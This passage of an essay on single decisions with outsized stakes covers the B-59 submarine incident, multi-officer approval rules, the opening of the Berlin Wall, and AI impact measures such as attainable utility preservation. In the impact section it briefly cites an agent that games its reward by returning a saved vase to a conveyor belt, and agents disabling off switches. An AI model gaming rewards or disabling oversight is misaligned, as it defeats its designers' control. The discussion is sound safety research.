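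Nikolai Shumkov, who commanded B-130, denied in 2002 that any such thing had happened and said that Orlov could not have been close enough to overhear such a conversation. Komarov agrees that Arkhipov stayed calm and defused the situation, and accepts that Savitsky may have called for tubes 1 and 2 in the heat of the moment. But he calls the story that Arkhipov cancelled a nuclear launch a legend. He doubts that any document will ever settle the matter, because the crew had to destroy the rough log after a time and a captain is unlikely to have recorded a breach of the rules in the clean copy.

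Orlov, Ketov and Leonenko all say Savitsky called for the torpedo to be made ready, which is short of an order to fire it. The incident on the surface is better supported than the one underwater, because Leonenko's memoir matches Ketov's account and Arkhipov described the same aircraft and searchlights. Savitsky may also have lost his temper both times. None of these accounts describes three officers voting.

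### Whose consent was necessary?

According to Peace News, Savitsky needed both Arkhipov and Maslennikov to agree before he could fire. But the National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020) reports that agreement between the captain and the political officer was normally enough, that Maslennikov agreed to the launch, and that Arkhipov was there by coincidence. On this account, two officers could have fired the torpedo if no senior member of the brigade's staff had been aboard.

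The orders that participants described are hard to reconcile with either version. Arkhipov quoted point 8 of the commander's written instructions, which allowed the commander to use conventional weapons if the navy's commander-in-chief ordered it or if someone attacked the submarine. Shumkov told a newspaper that a conventional torpedo required the commander-in-chief's order, overlooking the exception for an attack, and that a nuclear torpedo required an order from the defence minister. Komarov quotes the political officer as saying that his job was to check the decoded message from Moscow. A second person therefore had to agree that an order was authentic, but this check did not cover a decision the captain made himself.

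The National Security Archive reports a much looser oral instruction for captains to use the nuclear torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the hull. Nobody reports a hole in B-59, so even this instruction would not have allowed what Savitsky is said to have ordered. But a frightened captain might have decided he could not wait for a hole.

Arkhipov's presence on B-59 was partly a coincidence. Orlov mentions that officers from the brigade's headquarters sailed on the submarines, and the brigade's commander, Vitali Agafonov, was on B-4. As chief of staff, Arkhipov had to travel on one of the boats, but there is no sign that anyone put him on B-59 to guard the torpedo. The other captains faced similar pressure. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines in the Cuban missile crisis*, concludes that poor communications and failing equipment might have led commanders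 to consider using nuclear weapons more than once.

### Did Arkhipov prevent a nuclear war?

Arkhipov could clearly have acted differently. If Ketov and Leonenko are right, he could have followed Savitsky below, as most people would have done under fire, or failed to notice the signal. As the senior officer on board, he could also cancel the dive himself, whether or not any rule required his consent.

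It is less certain that the torpedo would have been fired without him. Savitsky had asked the crew to prepare it, but he still had to choose a target and order them to fire. The warhead also needed some preparation, and some people think the order was only a brief loss of temper, according to The National Interest's *En Route to Cuba, a Russian Submarine Almost Destroyed the World*. The torpedo crew had hesitated over conventional weapons shortly before. But they obeyed when Leonenko swore at them, and a dive would have cut Savitsky off from the light signals that showed he was wrong.

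Even a nuclear explosion at sea might not have led to general war. The same day, Soviet gunners in Cuba, acting without an order from Moscow, shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot. American commanders pressed Kennedy to attack, as Komarov describes, but he held back, and by the next day the two governments had reached a settlement. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, both wanted a way out. Khrushchev could have disowned the captain, and Kennedy could have limited his reply to the submarines.

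But Kennedy would have found it much harder to overlook the loss of several ships and their crews than the loss of one pilot. The Americans did not know that the submarines had nuclear torpedoes, so they might have taken the explosion for a deliberate attack ordered by Moscow. Their bombers were already in the air and their missiles were ready to fire. Kennedy dreaded a clash with a submarine. Arkhipov quotes a memoir by Kennedy's brother in which the president asks whether they can avoid having their first exchange with a submarine, "almost anything but that".

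Suppose that without Arkhipov there was a 10 percent chance that Savitsky would have fired, and that one nuclear torpedo had a 30 percent chance of leading to general war. Arkhipov would have reduced the chance of war by 3 percentage points. If the war would have killed a hundred million people, his judgment saved three million lives in expectation, even though there was a 97 percent chance that war would not have happened without him. The 10 and 30 percent figures are guesses, but they show why Arkhipov can deserve a great deal of credit without having "saved the world". His case is stronger than Petrov's, because fewer other people could have stopped the mistake before a weapon was fired.

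### How many officers should have to agree?

Whatever the rules on B-59 were, requiring several people to agree is a common safeguard for dangerous decisions. If three officers err independently and each approves an unjustified launch 10 percent of the time, requiring all three to agree reduces the chance of approving one to 0.1 percent. But if each also refuses a justified order 10 percent of the time, the rule blocks about 27 percent of justified orders, because all three officers approve only 72.9 percent of them (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

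A *k*-of-*n* rule allows an action when at least *k* out of *n* people approve it. If each person wrongly approves with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

P(wrong launch) = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from *n*. A justified order fails if at least *n* − *k* + 1 people wrongly refuse, so the same formula, with *n* − *k* + 1 in place of *k*, gives the chance of that failure.

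The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied this trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). They compared a hierarchy, in which a project needs approval from two successive evaluators, with a "polyarchy", in which a project that one evaluator rejects can still go ahead if another accepts it. The hierarchy approves fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones. Which system is better depends on how many of the proposals are good and how serious each kind of error is. Sah and Stiglitz extended the analysis to committees in 1988.

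These figures change if some of the officers' errors have a common cause. Suppose that this cause makes all three wrong together 5 percent of the time, which is half of each officer's 10 percent error rate, and that the rest of their errors are independent.

| Rule | Wrong launch, independent errors | Justified order blocked, independent errors | Wrong launch, common cause | Justified order blocked, common cause |
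|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 0.1% | 19.2% | 5.0% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% | 5.0% | 19.2% |

With the common cause, the unanimous rule allows 50 times as many unjustified launches as it does with independent officers. Adding more officers hardly helps. Ten officers with the same error rates would still unanimously approve about 5 percent of unjustified launches, and they would block about 45 percent of justified ones. The same would be true of a panel of AI models that shared their errors.

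The common cause also weakens the case for unanimity over a majority. If a wrong launch is as bad as a missed one and the officers judge independently, requiring all three to agree is better than requiring two only when captains propose more than nine unjustified launches for every justified one. With the common cause, that threshold rises to 18. A navy might still reasonably prefer unanimity if it thinks that its captains' unauthorised nuclear launches would be unjustified far more often than that, or that a wrong launch is much worse than a missed one. But it should not expect a wrong-launch rate of one in a thousand.

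Several common causes could have led Savitsky, Arkhipov and Maslennikov to make the same mistake aboard B-59. They breathed the same air, heard the same explosions and had no reliable contact with Moscow. Their news of the crisis came from snatches of American radio broadcasts. The same searchlights blinded everyone on the conning tower. If the three had voted underwater on whether the war had started, their votes would have been worth much less than three independent opinions. In Ketov's and Leonenko's accounts, Arkhipov was useful because he saw a light signal that Savitsky had missed and had enough authority to act on it. A junior officer who saw the signal might have hesitated to contradict his captain.

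### Always and never

Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they give a proper order, and never to go off by accident or without one. A measure that helps with one aim tends to interfere with the other, a problem the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the "always/never" dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Armed forces therefore cannot avoid the trade-off by making the weapons as hard to fire as possible.

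The dilemma is especially difficult for submarines because they are often out of contact. If B-59 could fire its nuclear torpedo only after a message from Moscow, an enemy could make the weapon useless by keeping the submarine underwater, as the Americans were doing without knowing that the torpedo was there. The oral instruction that the National Security Archive describes would have solved this problem by giving the captain more freedom, but it would also have relied on his judgment when he was exhausted and cut off. Requiring only the consent of officers on board is a compromise, since it works without a radio but leaves the decision to people under the same strain.

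Scott Sagan, another political scientist, argues that extra safeguards can also create new ways to fail. In one of his examples in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the American air force had turned a radar in New Jersey towards Cuba during the crisis for extra warning of an attack. On the morning of 28 October, the day after the incident on B-59, the radar's operators reported a missile heading for Florida, a false alarm that would not have happened without the extra radar. They had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two.

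In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan describes three ways backups can fail to make a system safer. Several may fail from a common cause, as in the calculation above. People may take less care because they assume someone else will catch a mistake. Or an organisation may feel safe enough to take risks it would otherwise avoid. For example, a navy that trusted a three-officer rule might be more willing to send nuclear torpedoes into a crisis. The arithmetic leaves out the last two problems because it treats each officer's error rate as fixed. If three officers would each err 10 percent of the time alone but 30 percent of the time when relying on one another, sharing the decision raises the chance of a unanimous mistake from 0.1 to 2.7 percent, even if their errors stay independent.

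Defenders of redundancy reply that it often works in practice. Martin Landau, in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), argued that an organisation can be more reliable than any of its parts if the parts can fail separately and take over from one another. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts found support for this on American aircraft carriers. Many people there monitor the same landing, often from different places, and even a junior sailor who sees something wrong can stop flight operations.

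The carriers are good evidence that extra checks need not make people careless. But their crews practise constantly and soon find out about their mistakes, whereas no submarine crew had ever had to decide whether to start a nuclear war. Stopping a landing also does little harm, because the aircraft can usually go round and try again, so it makes sense to give everyone a veto.

A refusal to fire a torpedo can sometimes be reversed. If Arkhipov had been wrong about the signal, Savitsky might still have been able to dive and fire a few minutes later, unless the Americans had sunk the submarine first. The 27 percent figure for blocked orders is based on the assumption that every refusal is final, so it overstates the harm of a veto when there is time to reconsider. It is more realistic for a missile crew with only minutes before enemy warheads arrive. Sagan's objections are strongest where the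 extra people share the same information and expect one another to catch mistakes. A second officer who can see something the captain cannot, and can make him wait, avoids much of that problem.

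## How a remark opened a border: Günter Schabowski in 1989

Petrov and the officers of B-59 knew that a mistake could start a war, but Günter Schabowski, by most accounts, had no idea that much depended on what he was about to say. At about 7 p.m. on 9 November 1989, he told reporters at a press conference in East Berlin that new travel rules applied at once. Four and a half hours later, guards at a crossing in the Berlin Wall stopped checking papers and let the crowd walk into the West. The rules he had read out did not open the Wall, so its opening depended mostly on what other people did in between.

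### The travel rules and the embargo

People were leaving East Germany (the German Democratic Republic, or GDR) in large numbers in the autumn of 1989. Hungary had opened its border with Austria to them in September. From 4 November they could also leave through Czechoslovakia, and about 50,000 did so within days before the Czechoslovak government demanded that East Germany solve the problem itself. On 6 November the ruling communist party published a draft travel law that allowed thirty days abroad a year and almost no Western currency. Demonstrators jeered at it. The next day the Politburo, the party's leadership, told officials to bring the part of the law on leaving for good into force early.

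Four officers from the Interior Ministry and the Stasi, the secret police, met at 9 a.m. on 9 November to write the rule, according to Chronik der Mauer's *Chronicle 1989*. They thought the assignment made little sense, Hertle writes, because it favoured people who wanted to emigrate over people who wanted to visit the West and come home. So they added private visits, but kept control over them by requiring a visa, which only passport holders could get. Only four million East Germans had passports. Everyone else would have to apply for one and then wait at least four more weeks.

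The officers also embargoed the news until 4 a.m. on 10 November, which gave the police and border units the night to prepare. Teaching material from the Bavarian agency for civic education, BLZ (2019), explains that the leadership wanted to send the expected crowds to the registration offices instead of the border.

Several Politburo members approved the draft during a smoking break, and the Council of Ministers, the East German cabinet, had until 6 p.m. to agree to it in writing. At about 4 p.m. the party leader, Egon Krenz, read it to the Central Committee, the larger body meeting that day. "No matter what we do in this situation, we'll be making the wrong move," he added. He then undid the officers' preparations by telling the government's spokesman to release the news immediately and handing the text to Schabowski, the party's spokesman, to announce that evening.

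Hertle thinks that the first of these decisions could have been corrected, because the government's spokesman knew about the embargo, but that the second was irreversible. "Irreversible" seems too strong, since Schabowski did not read the text out until 6:53 p.m., and until then anyone who knew about the embargo could have tried to reach him. Hertle's chronology in *Sofort unverzüglich* lists an objection from the Justice Ministry at 5:45 p.m., so the draft was not even settled. But Schabowski had missed the smoking break and Krenz's reading, and he put the paper among his notes without checking it.

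### What Schabowski said and what the news reported

World History Commons' *Guenter Schabowski's Press Conference in the GDR International Press Center* transcribes the last eight minutes of the event. An Italian reporter, Riccardo Ehrmann, asked whether the draft travel law had been a mistake. After a long and halting answer, Schabowski mentioned a new rule that allowed every citizen to leave through any border crossing. Reporters shouted questions about when it applied and whether people needed passports. He put on his glasses and read the text aloud very quickly. The rule let people apply for private trips without giving a reason and instructed police offices to issue exit visas without delay.

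Someone asked again when the rule took effect. Schabowski looked through his papers and replied, "According to my information, immediately, without delay." His colleague Gerhard Beil said quietly that the Council of Ministers had to decide that. Schabowski did not correct his answer, and a few minutes later several journalists hurried out of the room.

Schabowski got the date wrong, but he still described a process of applications and visas. When a reporter asked what would happen to the Wall, he called it a fortified state border and linked its future to Western disarmament. The American anchorman Tom Brokaw, who interviewed him right afterwards, told viewers that East Germans could cross from the next morning.

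The news agencies went further. At 7:05 p.m. the Associated Press reported that the GDR was opening its border, and at 7:41 the German agency DPA reported that the border was open. West German television, which many East Germans watched every evening, led with the story at 8 p.m. At 10:42 the anchorman of a late news programme announced that the gates in the Wall stood wide open. The programme then cut live to a closed crossing, which it treated as an exception.

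Hertle calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for a false belief that leads people to make it true. Merton's best-known example is a sound bank that collapses because its customers hear it is failing and withdraw their money. In Berlin, people believed the border was open, and so many went to see it that the guards opened it.

The wording had little effect by itself. On 4 November the deputy interior minister had told state television that officials would quickly process applications to leave permanently and refuse them only in exceptional cases. This was close to what Schabowski read out five days later, but according to Chronik der Mauer almost nobody believed it. On 9 November, the announcement came from a member of the Politburo on live television, he included private visits and the word "immediately", and Western broadcasters told East Germans that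 it was true. State television tried to slow things down by explaining the rules again at 10:28 p.m., with no visible effect.

### Harald Jäger at Bornholmer Straße

Harald Jäger, a Stasi lieutenant colonel, ran passport control that night at Bornholmer Straße, the largest crossing between East and West Berlin. In *The Surprising Human Factors Behind the Fall of the Berlin Wall*, the historian Mary Elise Sarotte (2018) reconstructs his evening from interviews with him, Stasi documents and television footage. He was eating dinner, eleven hours into a 24-hour shift, when he saw Schabowski on television and shouted "Bullshit!" He rang his superior, Colonel Rudi Ziegenhorn, who told him that nothing had changed. Jäger later estimated that he made about 30 calls that night, and he got much the same answer each time.

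Jäger recalled in an interview published by KALW (2014) that between 10 and 20 people came to the crossing straight after the press conference. BNN's *9. November 1989* puts the crowd at about 100 by 7:30 p.m. and 1,000 after the 8 p.m. news. But at 8:15, East Berlin police reported only 80 people at three crossings combined. The police figure dates from that evening and is probably more reliable than later memories, which would mean the rush began after the television news. Bornholmer Straße had between 500 and 1,000 people by 9:30 and tens of thousands by 11:15.

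The crowd grew from 20 people to 10,000 over those four hours, which is about nine doublings, or one roughly every half hour. Anyone giving orders based on a half-hour-old report was therefore planning for a crowd about half the real size.

The one substantial order Jäger received made things worse. At 9:20 p.m., according to Orte der Einheit's *Bornholmer Strasse*, his superiors told him to let the "most rebellious" people out and stamp the photographs in their identity cards. The stamp barred them from returning, but nobody told them. The Stasi called this a "valve solution", expecting it to relieve the pressure. Instead, the rest of the crowd saw that making enough noise got people through, and grew louder. When some young parents came back from a quick look at the West and learned that they could not go home to their sleeping children, Jäger disobeyed his orders and let them in.

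By then Jäger was angry. Ziegenhorn had secretly let him listen to a call with more senior officers, and one of them had asked whether Jäger was a coward. He was also due to get the results of a cancer test the next day. Shortly before 11:30 p.m. he asked his men whether they should shoot all these people or open up, and then told Ziegenhorn that he was ending all controls. In Sarotte's account, Ziegenhorn disagreed and Jäger ended the call. A newsletter, Continental Wire's *The Night Nobody Was in Control*, has Ziegenhorn answer, "It's fine, son." Sarotte's version is much better researched, but according to the newsletter the written report of the night later disappeared, so the exchange seems to depend on memory. According to an inscription at the bridge, recorded in Fotoeins' *My Berlin* (2017), 20,000 people had crossed by 12:15 a.m.

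### Where another response would have stopped it

If Krenz had left the embargo alone, the guards would have had instructions by morning and most travellers would have queued at police offices. If Schabowski had listened to Beil, or had read to the last sentence of the press release, which set its publication for 10 November, the news agencies would have had a less dramatic story. The agencies could also have reported the applications and visas that he did mention.

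The government's best remaining chance was probably between 7 and 8:30 p.m., when few people had reached the crossings. If Krenz himself had gone on television and said clearly that nobody could cross that night, many others might have stayed home. But the Central Committee's meeting ran over until about 8:45 p.m., and nobody there had noticed the press conference or the reaction to it. The border guards' calls went to deputies, or deputies of deputies, who could not reach their own superiors.

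After that, the government could have closed the border only by force, and it had strong reasons not to. The state was close to insolvency. In the spring, its debt to the West had grown by 500 million Valutamarks (its unit for Western currency) each month. Its envoy had just asked West Germany for loans of 12 to 13 billion marks, which it could not have obtained after violent repression. About 1.4 million people had demonstrated across the country in the week up to 4 November. In July, the Soviet Union had formally given up its claim to a right to intervene in allied countries, and it now kept its 350,000 soldiers in East Germany in their barracks. Hertle considers this the most important condition for a peaceful outcome.

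A violent reversal remained possible for about two days. At 12:20 a.m. army commanders raised the alert level for some 12,000 border soldiers in Berlin, but no further orders came and the regiments' commanders stood them down. Igor Maximychev, the deputy Soviet ambassador, decided not to tell Moscow during the night because he feared a hasty reaction. On 10 November the army put two elite units on alert, and the next morning the defence minister asked a general whether he was ready to march two regiments to the Brandenburg Gate. One accurate sentence at 7 p.m. on 9 November might have kept the border closed, but by midnight closing it would have taken soldiers.

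Schabowski's remark opened the border because broadcasters reported it, crowds gathered, and guards hesitated. None of this depended on his own resources, so capping them would have changed nothing.

### Did the remark decide anything?

Schabowski could easily have given a different answer, "tomorrow morning", which was the official plan. People would have acted on that answer too. Reporters would have passed it on, as Brokaw did, and the police offices would have opened for applications. The remark meets the first two conditions for a decisive judgment. The third is that nothing later would have led to the same result anyway, and whether the remark meets it depends on which result one means.

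The border would probably have opened in some form without Schabowski's remark. The new rules would have let many passport holders visit the West within days, and hundreds of thousands of others wanted to leave. At the end of October, some of the party's economists had suggested that the government hint at a future without the Wall in return for West German credit. But the remark probably decided that the border opened that night and without any controls. As a result, the next head of government, Hans Modrow, could no longer offer to open the Wall in exchange for loans. A slower opening might have left him something to bargain with, though an almost bankrupt state without Soviet protection might not have lasted much longer.

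Jäger's decision had less influence on whether the Wall opened that night than on how peacefully it opened. Most of the other crossings in the inner city had opened by midnight. Bornholmer Straße's opening may have been part of the reason, but the guards at those crossings faced the same broadcasts and similar crowds. In The Local's *The guard who opened the Berlin Wall* (2014), Jäger credits the crowd with opening the Wall and takes credit only for the lack of bloodshed.

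Sarotte thinks the night could have ended very differently under another officer, and mentions Stasi men who later recalled being anxious to start "spraying bullets". But one of Jäger's colleagues thought the crowd would hang them from the flagpole if they fired. Officers at the other crossings did not open fire either. However, Jäger faced the heaviest crowd before anyone had set an example, and a panicking officer could have caused many deaths in a few minutes.

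### Accident, necessity or intention

Sarotte stresses that events could easily have gone another way. Mark Stout's review of her book *The Collapse* (2014) quotes her description of the opening as "accidental and contingent". Hertle rejects the view that the opening was bound to happen, which he calls "retrospective determinism", a phrase from the sociologist Reinhard Bendix. He also rejects the view that it was a string of accidents. In his account, the economic crisis and the loss of Soviet support narrowed the leadership's options but did not determine which it would choose.

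These positions are closer than they sound. Sarotte accepts that broader forces were at work and claims only that the Wall would not have opened "when and how it did" without Jäger. The two historians differ more over the travel rules. As Stout summarises her book, a mid-level official went beyond his instructions and wrote a text that gutted the travel restrictions with immediate effect. In Hertle's account, the passport requirement would still have kept most people from leaving at once. The text Schabowski read out supports Hertle, since people had to apply and the police had to issue visas. It was still a real concession, because officials could refuse only in exceptional cases. If Hertle is right, the text alone would have produced long queues at police stations, and the night's events depended much more on Krenz, Schabowski and the news agencies than on the text.

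A third view is that Schabowski knew what he was doing. *The man whose words brought down the Berlin Wall*, a Conversation article whose author interviewed Schabowski in 2007, points out that he had already promised West Berlin's mayor genuine freedom of travel and agreed with Krenz that the rules should cover short visits. At the press conference he interrupted another reporter to call on Ehrmann, who said about twenty years later that a mysterious caller had encouraged him to ask about the travel law. Schabowski maintained that his paper gave no clear date, while Krenz blamed him for overlooking the date.

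Schabowski's own running order, which Hertle reproduces, placed the announcement just before the end. This is good evidence that he meant to announce something important, but much weaker evidence that he meant to open the border that night. In the transcript he looks to his colleagues for help, cannot answer a question about passports, and says he is speaking carefully because he is not up to date. During the interview with Brokaw he asked an assistant to show him the text again. On the disputed date, Hertle's evidence favours Krenz, although a careful reader would still have had to choose between the written embargo and Krenz's own request to release the news. Both men later claimed the decision to open the border as their own, which is a reason to be wary of what either said about it afterwards.

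### A choke point that nobody had marked

Schabowski had no warning that his answer could have serious consequences. Petrov had a siren and a procedure, and the officers of B-59 had written orders about their torpedoes, but no rule required a second person to approve what Schabowski said about dates. A spokesman who misreads a notice normally only has to issue a correction the next day.

The good outcome also makes the case easy to misjudge. The government had used the Wall to keep its citizens in, and at least 140 people had died there. Wiener Zeitung's *Deutsche Einheit nicht vollendet* (2009) reports that 31 serving and former heads of state and government came to Berlin to celebrate the twentieth anniversary of its opening. Few people regret that the embargo failed or that the guards had no orders. But the same failures could have produced a massacre, and a false report that spreads the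 same way can ruin a bank or start a riot.

On 8 November, an official listing the positions in East Germany where one judgment could decide a great deal would have included the Politburo and the border commanders, and perhaps the officers in charge of the crossings, but would have had little reason to add the party's spokesman. Nobody could have told from Schabowski's job description that his position would become a choke point. It became one only after Krenz gave him the paper, and only because a great many other people were ready to respond to what he said.

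A list made in advance can therefore cover the choke points that someone designed, such as the authority to launch a missile, but it will miss some that arise by accident. An AI system that answered travellers' questions for a border agency would probably not be on the list. Some of the protection has to come from the people who respond to a mistake. In Berlin, it would have helped if the guards had known what to do when nobody answered their questions, and if someone outside the Central Committee's meeting had been authorised to correct a false report within the hour.

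## Why limits on resources do not limit what a judgment decides

The point about capping Schabowski's resources also applies to AI systems. A resource cap limits what a system uses or acquires, but the outcome at a choke point comes from resources that other people have already assembled, such as missiles, crews and launch procedures. If both claims are true, tightening the cap does not change the stakes of the judgment.

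Consider a warning classifier, a program that reads one batch of satellite data and outputs a single bit, "attack" or "no attack". It has one second of computation, no network connection and no memory of earlier batches. Suppose that no attack is under way, that commanders who receive the answer "attack" fire their missiles half the time, and that firing them kills ten million people. The stakes of the answer are then five million lives. These figures, like the others used for the classifier below, are illustrative.

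The premise about caps is true almost by definition, as long as someone enforces the cap. The premise about other people's resources is a factual claim that is false for many systems. The theorem prover in Turner's thesis, which turns the Earth into computing hardware, would itself have to seize that hardware, so a cap that stopped the seizure would prevent the harm. A cap would not constrain the classifier, because it acquires nothing.

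The argument also assumes that people respond to the answer the same way whether the cap is tight or loose. If commanders learned that the classifier had only a tenth of a second to examine the data, they might trust it less and fire less often, which would lower the stakes. But they might instead trust it more, because a small program with no network connection seems harmless, so a designer cannot rely on either reaction.

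### Four caps on the classifier

Cutting the computation time from one second to a tenth of a second leaves the stakes at five million lives, but it may make the classifier less accurate. If the classifier wrongly labels one quiet batch in 10,000 an "attack", the expected loss is 500 lives per quiet batch. If the shorter time limit raises that rate to three in 10,000, the expected loss rises to 1,500. A spending cap has no effect because the classifier never buys anything.

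A cap on the number of actions is more useful. Limiting a classifier to ten answers instead of 1,000 reduces false alarms from 0.1 to 0.001 on average. But each answer still has the same stakes, and the cap leaves the other 990 batches unexamined, so it would cause the classifier to miss an attack in any of them.

Limiting the output to one bit prevents the classifier from writing a persuasive but false report or sending code to another machine. However, it can still give either of the two answers that matter, so the stakes stay the same. The limit also rules out a third answer, "cannot tell", because choosing among three answers requires about 1.58 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 3). If commanders responded to "cannot tell" by checking the raw data, a slightly larger output would be safer.

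*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* describes a case in which designers want a tiny output to have a huge effect. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and two AI systems each supply one coordinate for aiming a laser at it. The designers make each system keep its impact low on the assumption that the other is switched off, in which case the laser would miss whatever coordinate the system gave. Together, the two coordinates are enough to deflect the asteroid because someone else has already built the laser.

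### Measuring control in bits

Limiting the output would limit the stakes if an agent's control over the world depended on how much information it could send. Empowerment, the measure of control mentioned earlier, treats control in this way. In its simplest form:

empowerment = max I(A; S′), over all ways of choosing A

Here A is the agent's action and S′ is the later state of its surroundings. Their mutual information, I(A; S′), is the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later state. Its maximum is the capacity of the channel between the two.

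An agent that chooses among *n* actions at each of *T* steps has at most *T* × log₂ *n* bits of empowerment, as *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows. For the classifier, the maximum is one bit. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) tested agents in a gridworld, a simulated room divided into squares. They chose among five actions, including standing still, at each of up to 20 steps. Their maximum is about 46 bits, although they could do little more than push a crate around.

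In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) considered penalising empowerment to keep AI systems from gaining too much influence. A cleaning robot, for example, would then avoid carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it never meant to spill any. But they explained that the idea would fail as it stood, partly because empowerment measures "precision of control over the environment more than total impact". An agent that can only press or not press a button that cuts the power to a million homes has just one bit of empowerment. Conversely, an agent whose every action is written down has maximum empowerment, even if it affects nothing else. A penalty could even lead an agent to destroy a vase to remove its option of breaking it later.

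The same problem arises if people sometimes ignore the agent. When commanders act on half of the classifier's "attack" answers and never fire otherwise, its empowerment over the launch is about 0.32 bits, the same as its empowerment over a desk lamp would be if "attack" turned the lamp on half the time.

Some versions of empowerment would rate the classifier as having no control. *Empowerment* (2013) measures how much an agent's actions can affect what its sensors later detect. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) points out that influence then counts only as far as the agent can observe it. The classifier stops after one answer and receives no data about what happens next, so its empowerment is zero even if its answer starts a war.

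Recent variants do not solve this. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring empowerment per joule of energy, which resembles leverage but has bits in the numerator instead of stakes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that a person can have high empowerment without being able to attain any goal they might hold. They compare empowerment with a measure of power based on the probability of attaining each goal in a set. This measure is closer to stakes because it depends on what the person can achieve, but it weights all goals equally, so avoiding a nuclear war would count no more than getting a cup of coffee.

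### Two formulas for impact

An impact measure penalises an AI system for changing the world more than some baseline would. The system receives its usual reward for the task minus a penalty, which a designer can make heavier or lighter. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, base the penalty on the situations that an agent can no longer reach:

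*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1 / |S|) × Σ max(R(*s*′; *x*) − R(*s*; *x*), 0), summed over all states *x*

Here *s* is the current state, *s*′ is the baseline state and |S| is the number of possible states. R(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it cannot. Suppose there are 100 possible states, the agent could reach 60 of them after doing nothing, and pushing a box into a corner puts 15 of those 60 out of reach. The penalty for pushing the box is then 0.15. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

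Turner and his co-authors' method, called attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses a set of extra goals that the agent is not actually pursuing. It penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them:

PENALTY(*s*, *a*) = Σ | Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, ∅) |

R_AUP(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) − λ × PENALTY(*s*, *a*) / SCALE(*s*)

In these formulas, R(*s*, *a*) is the ordinary reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent could then expect if it pursued extra goal *i* as well as possible. The null action, ∅, means doing nothing. SCALE(*s*) is usually the sum of Qᵢ(*s*, ∅) over the extra goals, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

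In gridworlds, these methods worked well. Turner and colleagues found that five randomly generated extra goals were enough to keep an agent from pushing a crate into a corner, although none of the goals was about crates. The full version of AUP also avoided hitting a simulated human and did not disable its off switch. But when λ was above 1, agents stopped reaching their goal because the penalty for finishing the task exceeded the reward.

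The choice of baseline also affected the results. If the penalty compares the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted, a robot that earns a reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. To prevent this, Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that step, and Krakovna and colleagues use a variant of this "stepwise" baseline. For a classifier that acts only once, doing nothing at that step is the same as never having acted, so the two baselines are identical.

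A more serious difficulty for the classifier is that AUP protects the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out. The classifier has no options left once it has answered. If the extra goals concern only what it could do later, both answers have a penalty of zero, and the formula does not count the war. To make the war count, a designer has to write goals about the world, such as keeping cities intact, and weight them suitably, which requires knowing in advance what is at stake.

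### How the null action chooses the error

Suppose a designer has done this. Applying AUP to a warning system is an extrapolation from experiments on gridworlds. Let *p* be the classifier's estimate of the probability of an attack, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without a penalty, its expected reward is *p* for answering "attack" and 1 − *p* for answering "no attack", so it reports an attack when *p* is above 50 percent. Let D be the scaled penalty for departing from the null action, and assume for simplicity that D is the same whichever answer is the null action.

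If the null action is silence, which commanders treat as "no attack", the penalty falls on raising the alarm. The classifier does so only when *p* − λD > 1 − *p*, or

*p* > (1 + λD) / 2

In another design, the satellite's alarm goes to the commanders automatically unless the classifier stops it. Forwarding the alarm is then the null action, and the penalty falls on suppressing it. The classifier stops the alarm only when 1 − *p* − λD > *p*, or

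*p* < (1 − λD) / 2

| Size of penalty (λD) | Commanders get an alarm when the null action is silence | Commanders get an alarm when the null action is forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *p* above 50% | *p* above 50% |
| 0.5 | *p* above 75% | *p* above 25% |
| More than 1 | Never | Always |

Under a heavy penalty, the classifier either never raises an alarm or never suppresses one, depending on which of these its designer defined as "doing nothing". That definition then determines both the classifier's decision in every case and the kind of error it makes. The penalty shifts the reporting threshold just as changing the relative weights of false alarms and misses would, but a designer who thinks of it as general caution may not notice.

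Mixing the two baselines does not help. If the mixed baseline reports an attack with probability *b*, the penalty before scaling is proportional to 1 − *b* for "attack" and to *b* for "no attack". A heavy penalty then favours whichever answer the baseline gives more often. If the baseline is a fair coin toss, the two penalties are equal and do not affect the choice.

### Can a better baseline help?

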